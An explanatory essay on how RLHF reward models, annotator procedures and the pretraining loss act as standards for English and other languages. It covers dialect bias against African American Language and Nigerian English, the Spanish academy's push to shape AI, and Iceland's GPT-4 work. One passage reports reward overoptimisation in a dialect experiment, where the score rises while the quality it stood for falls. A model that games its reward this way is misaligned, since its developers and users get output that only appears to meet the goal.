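# Reward models and loss functions as substitutes for human judgement about language standards

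## How a score comes to judge language

Chat systems such as ChatGPT use numerical scores to learn which wording to produce. Early in training, the score measures how well the system predicts existing text. Later, it comes from a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Wording that scores well becomes more likely in the finished system's writing, so the scores in effect set standards for English usage, although developers did not build them for that purpose. Editors, teachers and language academies used to decide whether a sentence was correct, good or fit for its setting, but by the time they see a chat system's text, scores have already influenced its wording.

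*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on answers to 1,843 prompts. Each answer had two versions, one in White Mainstream English, the paper's term for standard American English, and one in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that Black people in the United States and Canada speak. For the question "What is identity theft?", the mainstream version begins "Identity theft is the unauthorized use of someone else's personal information", and the AAL version begins "Identity theft the unauthorized use of someone else personal information". On average, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher.

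The comparison is imperfect because the two texts are not always a *minimal pair*, meaning texts that differ only in the feature under test. Software produced the AAL versions by rule and garbled some of the spelling ("deatals" for "details"). On pairs that people had written, some of the 17 models scored the AAL version higher and others scored it lower. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found only small preferences in ten reward models, and their direction changed with the type of task.

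Even so, the scores on those 1,843 prompts did favour one kind of English. Mire and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of AAL in the data behind the models, and they don't point to any rule about dialect. They ran a dialect classifier over samples of the public data behind 13 of the models, and the average AAL score was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAL written by people. There is little public information about who made the judgements in that data. So the preference, unlike an editor's correction, may well not have been anyone's decision.

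### Four questions in one number

A low score for the AAL answer could reflect any of four judgements:

1. Is the sentence grammatical in its own variety?
2. Does it follow a codified standard, one that someone has set down in grammars and dictionaries?
3. Do readers like it?
4. Does anyone have the right to require a different wording?

A *language variety* here means a form of a language that a group or region uses, such as Nigerian English or AAL. A *language standard* is a norm that defines which spellings, words, grammar and style count as correct or suitable in a given setting.

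Different people can answer these questions, and their answers differ. AAL speakers should judge what is grammatical in AAL. Three of them had checked the grammatical rules in the rewriting software, and by majority vote they accepted each rule's output at least 91.4% of the time. Leaving out "is" is acceptable by that test but a mistake in codified standard American English, as school grammars confirm. Surveys can show what readers like, and the results can be surprising. Mire and colleagues cite a finding by Finch and colleagues (2025) that AAL speakers themselves rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one using standard American English.

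The question of right concerns *legitimacy*, the right of a person, body or procedure to set a standard for others, whether or not the standard is accurate or popular. A survey or grammar book therefore can't answer it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, similarly distinguishes correct outputs from legitimate ones. Coyne looks for the source of this right in things like consent, fairness and democratic representation, and finds it implausible that a lone paid rater has it. A random or representative group of raters might have it, provided the developers agree to be bound by the group's decisions.

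How to fix a score depends on which judgement went into it. If a reward model gives AAL low scores because its training data contained almost none, adding more AAL text may help. If the raters dislike AAL in a chatbot, more ratings from the same people will make the effect stronger. If the objection is that nobody had the standing to demand standard English, better data does not answer it.

### Standards before the score

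People often use the codified standard to answer all four questions at once. This habit reflects the belief that one variety is inherently better or more correct than the rest, which linguists call *standard language ideology*. Rosina Lippi-Green defines it as "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language", and she names schools, the media and the courts among the institutions that promote it. Milroy (2007) describes it as a by-product of the long drive towards uniformity, which left speakers with the sense that their language has one correct form. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) takes up James and Lesley Milroy's argument that politics and economics drive standardisation, which is not a natural development of the language.

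A variety becomes a standard because of its social position. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) list the usual criteria: a standard holds across regions, its users consider it the best form of the language, and reference works codify it. Institutions also enforce it, which separates it from ordinary convention. However, in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) restate linguists' position that all varieties are equally capable of expression, and add that no real community speaks the "standard" one. In *Standard Language Myth* (2019), Lippi-Green compares it to a unicorn, which most people could draw even though unicorns don't exist. Milroy grants that legal, commercial and official documents still need uniform language for clarity.

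The older authorities set standards under their own names. An academy publishes a grammar and a dictionary, and Spain's academy now wants a say in how AI systems write Spanish. A pupil can ask a teacher why a sentence was marked wrong, and an author can restore a word that an editor has cut. When Merriam-Webster called its Collegiate Dictionary "The Voice of Authority" in 1993, readers who disagreed knew they could write to the publisher.

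These authorities were open to argument, but that did not make them kind or even fair. Elnathan John recalls, in a post quoted by Ugwuanyi, that many African pupils "were flogged for using vernacular in school". *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination* (Curzan, Queen and colleagues, 2023) describes how judgements about language become judgements about people and limit their access to education and work. Still, people had something to dispute because the authorities published their rules, usually with reasons, and were responsible for both, whereas a reward model returns a number without a reason.

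### How developers make a chat model

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which developers have the model repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large collection of text. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number given by the *loss function*. In pretraining, this number is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next, so the loss function defines what counts as an error. Suppose that nearly all of the collection is standard American English. After "Identity theft", the word "is" will then produce a very small loss and the word "the" a somewhat larger one. If the collection were mostly AAL, "the" could well produce the smaller loss.

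The result is a *base model*, which predicts text but has not been trained on anyone's preferences. Schools and academies have already influenced it through the text it learned from. Platzgummer and colleagues cite the linguist Britta Schneider's argument that mass literacy and standardised print produced the large, uniform body of text that makes this kind of modelling possible.

A base model tends to reproduce the patterns in its sources, including harmful ones. To change that, most developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) or a closely related method. They pay people, called *annotators*, to read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Each recorded choice is a *preference comparison*. When several annotators judge the same pair, developers combine their choices, for example by majority. They then train the reward model on the comparisons until it tends to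 score the chosen answers above the rejected ones. The trained model can score any answer, including those no person has read.

The last step trains the *policy*, the language model meant to obtain high scores. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring wordings more probable. A *KL penalty* limits this change by lowering the score as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Researchers can still calculate an implied score from such a policy, and five of the 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested were trained this way.

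Developers had a good reason to adopt preference comparisons. A sum has a right answer and a computer program can be tested, but some tasks have no such check. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that developers use preferences where no right answer exists, as in choosing between two poems. Language standards do not fit neatly into either group, because spelling has right answers, relative to a given dictionary, and tone does not, yet one comparison covers both. Lambert concedes that combining preferences into a single reward made the optimisation tractable, but he also holds it responsible for many of the biases in RLHF. Coyne would have developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose a suitable procedure for each.

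### From a standard to readers' own usage

A reward score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the thing they care about. It is one of a series of stand-ins for a language standard, and part of the standard can be lost at each step. Someone turns the standard into written instructions, and annotators use the instructions to make choices. Developers fit a score to those choices, then train a policy until it habitually produces language that scores well. Readers may then pick up the policy's habits in their own writing and speech.

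Instructions to annotators are far shorter than the standards behind them. "Prefer the clearer answer" doesn't specify who should find it clearer, so an annotator will judge by whichever language variety seems normal. Small changes of wording also change the task. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?", where annotators apply the designers' view, with a question about what most people would find offensive, where they report the community's view. Public reasoning about the standards also tends to disappear at this stage. According to Lambert, outsiders normally never see such instructions. OpenAI released the instructions for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, but later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it.

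A preference comparison records an annotator's choice but not the reason for it. One annotator might reject the AAL answer as bad grammar, another might find it odd from a machine, and a third might have no objection but guess that the client wants standard English, yet all three would leave the same record. Ugwuanyi, drawing on work by Erfani, argues that annotators absorb the system's assumptions about "good language" even when those assumptions count against their own language variety. This claim is theoretical, with no figure for how many annotators it describes, and preference comparisons alone could not show whether it is true. The rating scale also affects the record. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint, so an annotator who thought two wordings equally good still had to favour one.

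Fitting a score to these choices removes the disagreement between them. If six out of ten annotators prefer the mainstream answer, majority rule records it as the winner and discards the other four votes, whereas recording the percentage would keep them. Coyne argues that the right method depends on the annotators' role. Treating dissent as noise makes sense if they are reproducing the designers' own view, but much less sense if they are evidence of what a divided community thinks. The score also extrapolates to language varieties that hardly appear in the comparisons.

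Training a policy against the score also risks *overoptimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for stalls or falls. *DiaLLM* (2026) shows how this can happen with dialect. The experiment rewarded models for using grammatical features that eWAVE, an atlas of varieties of English, lists for a target dialect. The training method that raised this reward most also produced the fewest surface markers of dialect in two of the three model families, according to a separate analysis that ignored the reward. Part of the problem was that the atlas records features that occur in a variety, many of them shared with other varieties, so it does not test whether a text reads as, say, northern English.

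Readers are the least predictable part of the sequence. Ugwuanyi counted the phrase "delve into", which commentators associate with ChatGPT, in a large corpus of online news. It appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. The timing fits an influence from chat systems, but those systems may have written some of the articles, in which case the count is weak evidence about people's habits. *Technohybridism* (2026) stresses that users also select, reject and modify machine wording, though only from the range that developers give them.

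A word can even lose standing because a policy uses it often. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, though no dictionary had changed its entry for the word. The post drew more than 17 million views and angry replies from Nigerians and others who had learned the word at school and used it in formal writing long before any chatbot did. Ugwuanyi treats the quarrel as one about who has the authority to judge English and whose ordinary vocabulary comes under suspicion.

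## Deciding whose standard the score should carry

Before collecting any comparisons, the builder of a reward model has to decide whose judgement the score will reproduce. That decision determines whom to hire, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for explaining whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. When they wrote, developers had generally not released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, so outsiders had little chance of working this out themselves.

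### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne separates three roles that a developer might want annotators to play. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgement by answering as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. Designers can then overrule any answer they think is wrong, because the aim was to reproduce their own judgement. Annotators may instead supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what some community believes or prefers. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, even if they started with a different opinion. Finally, annotators may hold *authority* as representatives of a population. Their decision then gives the designers a reason to act because of who made it, even if the designers think it mistaken.

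Suppose a customer in Lagos asks a courier company's assistant when a parcel will arrive. The assistant could reply "It will reach you next tomorrow" or "It will reach you the day after tomorrow". The replies differ only in how they name the day, and in Nigerian English they mean the same thing. A reader elsewhere might think "next tomorrow" is a mistake or misread the date. The table applies Coyne's advice to this pair and separates the two kinds of evidence.

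| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reliably apply the company's style guide | "Which reply fits our style guide?" | Compare them with the designers' own answers, or with each other | Majority vote; treat dissent as noise |
| Evidence of a fact | People who know Nigerian English well | "Is this grammatical in Nigerian English, and which day does it mean?" | See whether the annotators agree | Majority vote is usually enough |
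| Evidence of preferences | A sample of customers, or people who know their tastes | "Which reply would most customers in Nigeria prefer?" | Do not expect agreement, and do not use the designers' answers | Keep the percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative group from the population concerned | "Speaking for this community, should the assistant write this?" | As for preferences | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

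Under extension, the outcome depends on what the designers want. If their guide requires the assistant to match the customer's variety, "next tomorrow" is at least as good as the alternative. If the guide requires wording that any English speaker will understand, the alternative is better. A Nigerian annotator who disagrees with the guide should still apply it.

On the factual question, majority voting works only if the annotators know the variety. Coyne's defence of it relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns the accuracy of independent voters. Suppose three annotators judge separately whether the phrase is grammatical in Nigerian English. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, because most of them take the phrase for a mistake, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, and hiring more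 people like them will lower that figure further.

The preference question and the factual one could easily have different answers. Nigerian customers might use the phrase at home but still want a company to avoid it, much as the AAL speakers in Finch and colleagues' study trusted an AAL chatbot less.

The choice of population is far more contentious when the panel's votes carry authority. On a panel that represents all English-speaking users, Nigerians will be a minority in every vote about Nigerian usage. Coyne observes that majority rule gives the losers a reason to comply particularly when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. Speakers of a minority variety may never win a vote about language. A panel of Nigerian speakers avoids this problem and has a claim to decide how the assistant replies to Nigerians, but it has no obvious right to decide what the assistant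 writes to someone in Toronto.

Evidence and authority can be combined, as they are in a jury, whose verdict has force both because jurors look for the truth and because the court picked them at random. Authority cannot be combined with extension, because choosing representatives for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that gave them standing. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when the designers want to follow other people's preferences. A company whose own rule is "write as our customers prefer", for example, should recruit people who know what customers prefer.

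### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

InstructGPT's researchers were open about whose standard they used. Their 2022 paper, in a passage Coyne quotes, says "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and through those preferences to OpenAI's. They wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. To find annotators who judged as they did, they compared applicants' rankings with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, and graded applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts. Coyne classes all this as extension, and most of the procedure suits that aim.

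A screen of this kind can exclude a language variety without anyone intending it. If three of the ten items on a hypothetical test depended on Nigerian usages that the researchers take for errors, a Nigerian applicant who agreed with them about everything else would score 70% and fall below the cutoff. Under the extension model, this result would not count as a fault. Coyne accepts that a developer that wants its own judgement reproduced should expect annotators who resemble its designers.

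Anthropic's researchers took a different approach in their own 2022 paper, mostly leaving their annotators to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few who did very poor work, but did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on the money spent as a smaller, more closely checked collection. Coyne reads this as the evidence role, because the researchers trusted the workers for their skill in thinking about hard questions.

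Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, are more critical of the same policy, which they see as a failure to commit to clear guidelines. They contrast it with a warning by Askell and colleagues, who proposed those three terms in 2021, that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. They also cite experiments by Wu and Aji in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. If annotators take "next tomorrow" for bad grammar, the phrase might lower the rating of the courier's reply more than a wrong delivery date would.

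Both readings seem right. Anthropic gave its workers more independence than OpenAI did, but its policy did not specify what their ratings should be evidence of. A worker who marked down "next tomorrow" as unhelpful could have been reporting a fact about the phrase, a view common among customers or a personal dislike.

### When the roles conflict

Coyne describes three faults that arise when developers mix the roles carelessly. *Self-defeat* means parts of the procedure work against each other. A company might recruit Nigerian annotators for their knowledge of Nigerian English, then screen them for agreement with its designers and so lose the knowledge it wanted. Coyne finds milder cases in both 2022 papers. OpenAI otherwise hired annotators to copy its researchers' judgement, but it asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, as if they knew things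 the researchers did not. Anthropic wanted independent judgements but kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, where its staff could influence those judgements. Coyne allows that the project may have needed the channel.

*Fragmentation* starts with vague instructions. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify whose understanding of those words to use. With the parcel reply, some annotators might guess at company policy while others choose according to how they think assistants ought to write. The reward model then learns from a mixture that matches no one's standard. Coyne conjectures that this may partly explain why annotators in published work so often disagree, and he calls for experiments on how instructions affect their choices.

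*Misattribution* occurs when a developer's public account of its procedure does not match what it actually did. Suppose a company announces that Nigerian speakers decided how its assistant writes in Nigeria, although its own staff wrote the guide, dropped the annotators who disagreed and overruled the rest. Customers who object would complain about people who never had the power to decide otherwise. Coyne compares this to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering", in which responsibility appears to pass to the annotators while the designers keep most of the control. For anyone deciding whether to trust a score, this is the most serious of the three faults because it hides who they should complain to.

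### Whether paid annotators can hold authority

An obvious objection to the authority role is that annotators seem unable to bind a developer that writes their task, pays them and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that organisations can create roles with authority over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies to supervise their own conduct. A developer could likewise choose the question and the voting rule, and then not interfere with the result.

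The reply answers part of the objection. Payment alone is no obstacle, since judges draw salaries from the state whose actions they review. The developer's power to discard a result is a harder problem. An independent agency normally has a founding law, so a minister who dislikes a ruling cannot quietly convene another agency. A developer can reword the question, replace the annotators or train again on different data, and outsiders might never find out. Coyne has shown that annotators could hold authority, but developers would still have to give it to them by naming the population, drawing the panel from it by lot, publishing the question and promising in advance to follow the answer.

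Coyne's requirement is somewhat weaker. He holds that developers seldom consent explicitly to annotators' authority, but that their consent can sometimes be inferred from the role and the wording of the instructions. This seems too lenient, because misattribution becomes very easy if a question that begins "As a representative of the community" is enough to make someone a representative.

Research that Coyne places under the authority role also leaves designers with a good deal of power. In *jury learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) model every annotator in a dataset, and the person using the method chooses which groups decide and in what proportions. Making the choice of jury visible is an improvement, but the developer still makes that choice. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside body chosen for qualities such as representativeness picks written principles, and a language model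 applies them to answers. The public therefore influences the rules, but the developer still decides how to use them in training.

### The Spanish academy's claim

A language academy has public standing that hired annotators lack. The Real Academia Española (RAE) has overseen Spanish since 1713, under a charter from the Spanish Crown. *Language in the age of AI technology* (Erdocia, Schneider and Migge, 2025) examines how the RAE argues for a role in AI, mainly through a 24-page speech its president, Santiago Muñoz Machado, gave in 2023.

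Muñoz Machado complains that machines follow "the canon of Silicon Valley" instead of the norm shared by the Spanish-speaking academies. As evidence, he said in 2021 that the RAE's dictionary had 94,400 entries, while most automatic correctors used fewer than 80,000 words, taken from foreign dictionaries. He also warns that "digital dialects" could arise if models over-represent the usage of certain regions or programmers, which he thinks would threaten the unity of Spanish. The word counts show a gap in spelling correctors, but they are weak evidence about chat systems, which learn from running text and do not depend on a list of permitted words.

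Silicon Valley may not have a canon in the academy's sense. Schneider (2022), in *Multilingualism and AI*, argues that commercial language tools rest on customers' recorded usage, and that educational, aesthetic and linguistic norms do not guide their design. On this account, the tools could depart from the RAE's grammar without anyone writing a rival one. This describes prediction from large collections of text better than it describes RLHF, in which developers choose instructions and annotators.

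Erdocia and colleagues point out that the RAE's neutral Spanish, which supposedly belongs to no single country, resembles the anonymous machine language that the academy criticises. Both get their authority from seeming to be nobody's speech, although people with particular interests produced them. They also argue that the RAE's work on AI strengthens Madrid's position over the 22 other academies in its association, because the RAE manages the European funding and negotiates with the technology companies. Their close reading of speeches and documents can show how the academy justifies itself, but it can't measure the effect of academy norms inside a product.

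The RAE has no power to punish anyone, as its president acknowledges, so it has sought agreements. Its project *Lengua Española e Inteligencia Artificial* (LEIA, Spanish Language and Artificial Intelligence) brought in Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook. The RAE announced that participating companies had committed to following its criteria for good Spanish in products that include chatbots. It also planned to develop a certificate of good usage in agreement with the signatory companies and issue it to those that asked. This is a fairly weak check on the companies, because the certificate is voluntary and they help set its terms.

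The Spanish state has supported the project with money and further agreements. The government approved a grant of five million euros in July 2022, according to esmartcity.es (2022). EFE, the Spanish news agency, later reported that Google would use the RAE's dictionary to answer questions about Spanish words and its word list to correct text in Google's keyboard. In March 2024 the academy announced a checker for spelling, grammar and vocabulary, promised to consider regional varieties of Spanish, and described a planned observatory of new words (RAE, 2024). In April 2025 Spain's official gazette published an extension of the government's 2022 agreement with the academy (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Adenda de modificación y prórroga del convenio*, 2025). A wider agreement with ministries, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and other bodies followed in June (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución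 de 10 de junio de 2025*, 2025). In April 2026 CUNEF Universidad (2026) reported a joint seminar with the RAE on plain legal language and the AI tools that support it.

The promise about regional varieties has not satisfied every critic. Iglesias Sánchez (2025) argues in *Regulación del español en la inteligencia artificial* (also listed in English as *Regulation of Spanish in Artificial Intelligence*) that LEIA standardises and simplifies the language, and so ends the academy's earlier pan-Hispanic message of unity in diversity.

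Academy norms are also easier to build into a keyboard than into a reward model, because a keyboard can check each word against a list. To make a reward score reflect the RAE's grammar, a developer would have to turn the grammar into training examples, instructions for annotators or a separate penalty, and someone would have to apply it to sentences it does not cover.

### Icelandic volunteers and GPT-4

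Iceland offered to help OpenAI make its models write Icelandic properly. After a delegation led by Iceland's president visited American technology companies in May 2022, OpenAI began working with Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company. The Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (March 2023) announced that 40 volunteers had spent the previous few weeks training GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model.

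OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes a procedure in which GPT-4 produced four answers to a prompt, and a volunteer chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer. The editing matters for a language standard because it shows what the volunteer would have written. If all four answers were flawed, the choice alone would show only which was least bad.

OpenAI reports that RLHF produces results with as few as 100 examples, while Miðeind's earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had been disappointing. The RLHF effort started from GPT-4, which was already much better at Icelandic than its predecessor, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of RLHF. OpenAI acknowledged that mistakes remained after the first round. In an answer about babies napping outdoors, the model wrote "fersk hrein vindur" for "fresh clean wind", with the wrong adjective endings. The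 corrected version is "ferskur hreinn vindur".

According to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), which Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs wrote with Miðeind and the language technology centre Almannarómur, the aim of the RLHF round was to estimate how much effort a small language would need. The later work was mostly about text. The Icelandic side made over four billion words available to OpenAI, along with tests of the models' Icelandic. OpenAI used Icelandic text from this effort in GPT-4 Turbo and in the later models released by the time of the report, and Miðeind's tests confirmed gradual improvement with each update.

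No figure isolates the effect of the volunteers' choices. The improvement could have come from the added text, from changes such as GPT-4o's larger and more multilingual vocabulary, or from generally stronger models. The participants are also describing their own project. The case therefore supports the claim that a small country can get good text and tests into a large developer's work, but it is not good evidence that a few dozen annotators can get a model to follow a national standard.

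Iceland's parliament voted unanimously in 2014 to address the position of Icelandic in the digital age, which gave the wider effort a democratic basis. However, Miðeind assembled the 40 volunteers, and neither OpenAI nor the ministry presents them as a representative sample. In Coyne's terms, they look like sources of evidence about Icelandic grammar. That is probably enough to identify a wrong adjective ending, but not to decide which loanwords to accept or how much to expect of the second-language speakers who make up 18% of the population. For decisions about toxic speech and bias, the ministry wanted the public to take part through crowdsourcing, because these should "ideally not be left up to tech companies alone".

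### Developers' written rules on style

OpenAI also publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. The first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), was meant partly as guidance for the researchers and annotators who produce data for RLHF. That made it a tool for the extension role, and publishing it let the public see part of what the designers were asking for.

Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the current rules cover default personality and style, among much else. In its summary of an earlier update, OpenAI described the default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful. The guidance under "Use appropriate style" covered formatting and delivery, such as bullet points and code snippets, and aimed for clarity and usability. Such guidance doesn't settle how to word the parcel reply. "The day after tomorrow" is clearer to a reader in Toronto,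 but a reader in Lagos will understand either version.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company presents as a formal framework for model behaviour, leaves a good deal to users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes a relatively small set of rules that nobody can override from a larger set of defaults. For example, someone who asks the model to "roast" them should generally get the insults, despite a default policy against abuse. Under the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), localisation and personalisation should never override principles ranked above a "guideline", except for legal compliance. OpenAI encourages outside developers to respect this limit but does not require it. Whether a Nigerian version may prefer "next tomorrow" therefore depends on the rank of any rule that conflicts with it.

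Written rules also let outsiders check a developer's conduct. *SpecEval* (2025) collected answers from 16 models for three published specifications and had language models grade how well the answers complied. In the main analysis, a developer's own model judges the outputs of that developer's models against its specification. This is a sensible test of consistency, but if the judge and the tested model apply the same mistaken standard of good English, the judge may well approve the tested model's errors.

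Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also introduced in 2022, builds written principles into training. A language model replaces the annotators and compares answers using principles that people have chosen. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote one of its prompts for choosing the response that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Coyne treats the choice of principles as extension. The model's application of them is closer to evidence, because the model draws on its training text for the meaning of words such as "polite". If that text contains little Nigerian English, the model is likely to judge politeness by other speakers' conventions, even though the written principle doesn't mention any variety of English.

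### Weighing the claimants

Designers have a good claim to decide an assistant's manner. Coyne argues that no fact settles whether it should sound excited or neutral, and that companies have property rights in their products and a reputation to protect. If designers set the rule, responsibility also stays with people who can change the system. The objection is that a small and arbitrary group then decides for everyone else, and Coyne acknowledges this risk of elitism and paternalism.

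Coyne's argument about style only partly applies to dialect. He says that a community's beliefs and values settle whether a tone is culturally appropriate. A courier company may avoid "next tomorrow" for the same reason that a newspaper has a house style, but it has no right to decide that the phrase is bad English, because the usage of Nigerian speakers settles that. The reward score is low in both cases, so a policy trained on it could learn to avoid the phrase everywhere, including in a Nigerian user's letter to a relative.

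An expert body can keep those two judgements apart. Lexicographers and grammarians can explain that a phrase is standard in one variety and unknown in another, and they can publish their reasons for others to dispute. That makes them the best choice for questions of fact, provided they know the variety concerned, but it does not give them the right to impose the answer. Other Spanish-speaking countries can dispute the RAE's claim to speak for Spanish, and English has no single academy to consult.

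A representative panel is the only one of the four claimants meant mainly to supply legitimacy. It suits questions on which informed people will keep disagreeing, such as whether a public service's assistant should answer in the local variety by default. Its weak point is that someone has to choose the population before the panel exists. Even a fair panel may also vote for the prestige variety, because speakers of other varieties have often learned to think less of their own. Coyne's distinction between representation and diversity helps a little here. A panel can match the population's proportions and contain almost no speakers of a small variety, so a developer who wants to learn what harms those speakers should recruit more of them than their share of the population.

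Letting users choose the standard avoids many of these disputes, since two people can have different settings. It fits a default style that OpenAI already treats as adaptable, and it imposes the least on people. But choosing a variety helps little if the model writes it badly, and the models in the DiaLLM experiment often produced few features of the dialect they were meant to learn. Users who change nothing still get the developer's default. Many texts also have other readers, such as employers or customers, who had no say in the setting.

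No claimant is best for every part of the decision, which supports Coyne's proposal to split annotation by dimension. For the parcel reply, people who know Nigerian English should judge whether the phrase is grammatical and what it means, and a sample of Nigerian customers should report which version they prefer. The company can then set a default, publish it as its own choice and let customers change it. A panel would be worth its cost for broader questions, such as whether an assistant may treat Nigerian usages as errors when it corrects someone's writing.

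Someone still has to decide how much each separate judgement counts towards the final score, for example when the phrase is grammatical but 60% of customers prefer the alternative. Coyne notes that any single reward score already contains such weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately, and that the same three roles apply to setting them. A developer that consults experts and customers but sets the weights privately has kept the final decision, and should present the resulting standard as its own.

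## What the pretraining loss and text filters treat as good language

A model learns most of its usage in pretraining, before annotators compare its replies and without any annotator, panel or academy judging the wording. That usage depends largely on filter scores, which determine what text enters the training collection, and on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that text.

### The cross-entropy loss

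The standard pretraining loss is *cross-entropy*. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A token predicted at 0.20 costs 1.61 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one predicted at 0.01 costs 4.61. For a text of N tokens, the loss is the average of these costs:

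L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Training lowers this average, which is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in some collection "from" follows "My plan is different" 95 times in 100, and "to", a common British form, follows it the other 5 times. The table gives the loss for three possible predictions.

| Probability given to "from" | Cost when "from" comes next | Cost when "to" comes next | Average cost |
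|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.24 |

The best prediction gives "from" a probability of 0.95. A model that treated "from" as a near-certain rule would have a higher average loss, because it would be penalized heavily for each "to". Even the best prediction has an average loss of 0.20 nats, since writers vary and the earlier words do not show which form is coming.

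This calculation doesn't take correctness into account. If 5% of writers in the same collection put "should of" where the rest put "should have", the best predicted probability for "of" would be 0.05, the same as for "to". Both words would then add the same loss, although "to" is an ordinary form in another variety and "of" is an error in the codified standard. A common misspelling adds less loss than a correct but rare word.

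The model bases each prediction on all the earlier text, so a form that is rare overall can still be likely in context. After several paragraphs with British spelling, the best probability for "to" would be well above 0.05, and a letter in Nigerian English could make "next tomorrow" quite likely. A base model can therefore follow several standards if its training text contains enough of each.

Researchers often convert the pretraining loss to *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.61 gives a perplexity of 5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Smith and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had higher perplexity on African American English. The text was harder for these models to predict, but that does not make it worse English. A developer who used perplexity to measure quality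 would nevertheless treat it as worse.

### From a frequency to a rule

A model that gives "to" a probability of 0.05 and "from" a probability of 0.95 would reproduce the usage in its training text if the system picked each token at its predicted probability. Developers often change these probabilities with a setting called *temperature*. The system raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring them, which gives 0.9025 for "from" and 0.0025 for "to", or 99.7% and 0.3% after rescaling. The system will then use "to" about three times in 1,000, compared with 50 in the training text. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most likely token, so it never uses "to".

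A lower temperature is useful because unlikely tokens include many real mistakes, such as "should of". But it also removes "different to", which nobody has decided is a mistake. Someone who learned English from the system's output could easily conclude that it was one.

Chat systems tend towards the more common variety of a language. Smith and colleagues cite a comparison of replies to messages in eight non-standard varieties of English. Features of the writer's variety fell by over 84% in every case, and by over 96% for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English. Temperature may explain only some of this, since preference training can also make replies less varied.

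### Can probability stand in for grammar?

A sentence can be grammatical but very improbable, so probability is an imperfect measure of grammar, even though most text in a large collection is grammatical. Noam Chomsky gave the classic example in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable when he wrote it, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical, unlike the same words in reverse order.

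Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argued in 2017 for a closer connection between probability and *acceptability*, which is how natural a sentence seems to speakers. Both vary by degree, but sentence length and word frequency confound the comparison. Every added word lowers the probability of the whole sentence. Ten words predicted at 0.20 each have a total log probability of −16.1, and twenty have −32.2, though the longer sentence may be just as good. A sentence with rare words also usually has a low probability, however well constructed it is.

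One correction that they examined is the *syntactic log-odds ratio* (SLOR), which Pauls and Klein had proposed in 2012. It compares each word's probability in context with its overall frequency, then averages over the sentence:

SLOR = (1/N) Σ [ln p(word | earlier words) − ln p(word)]

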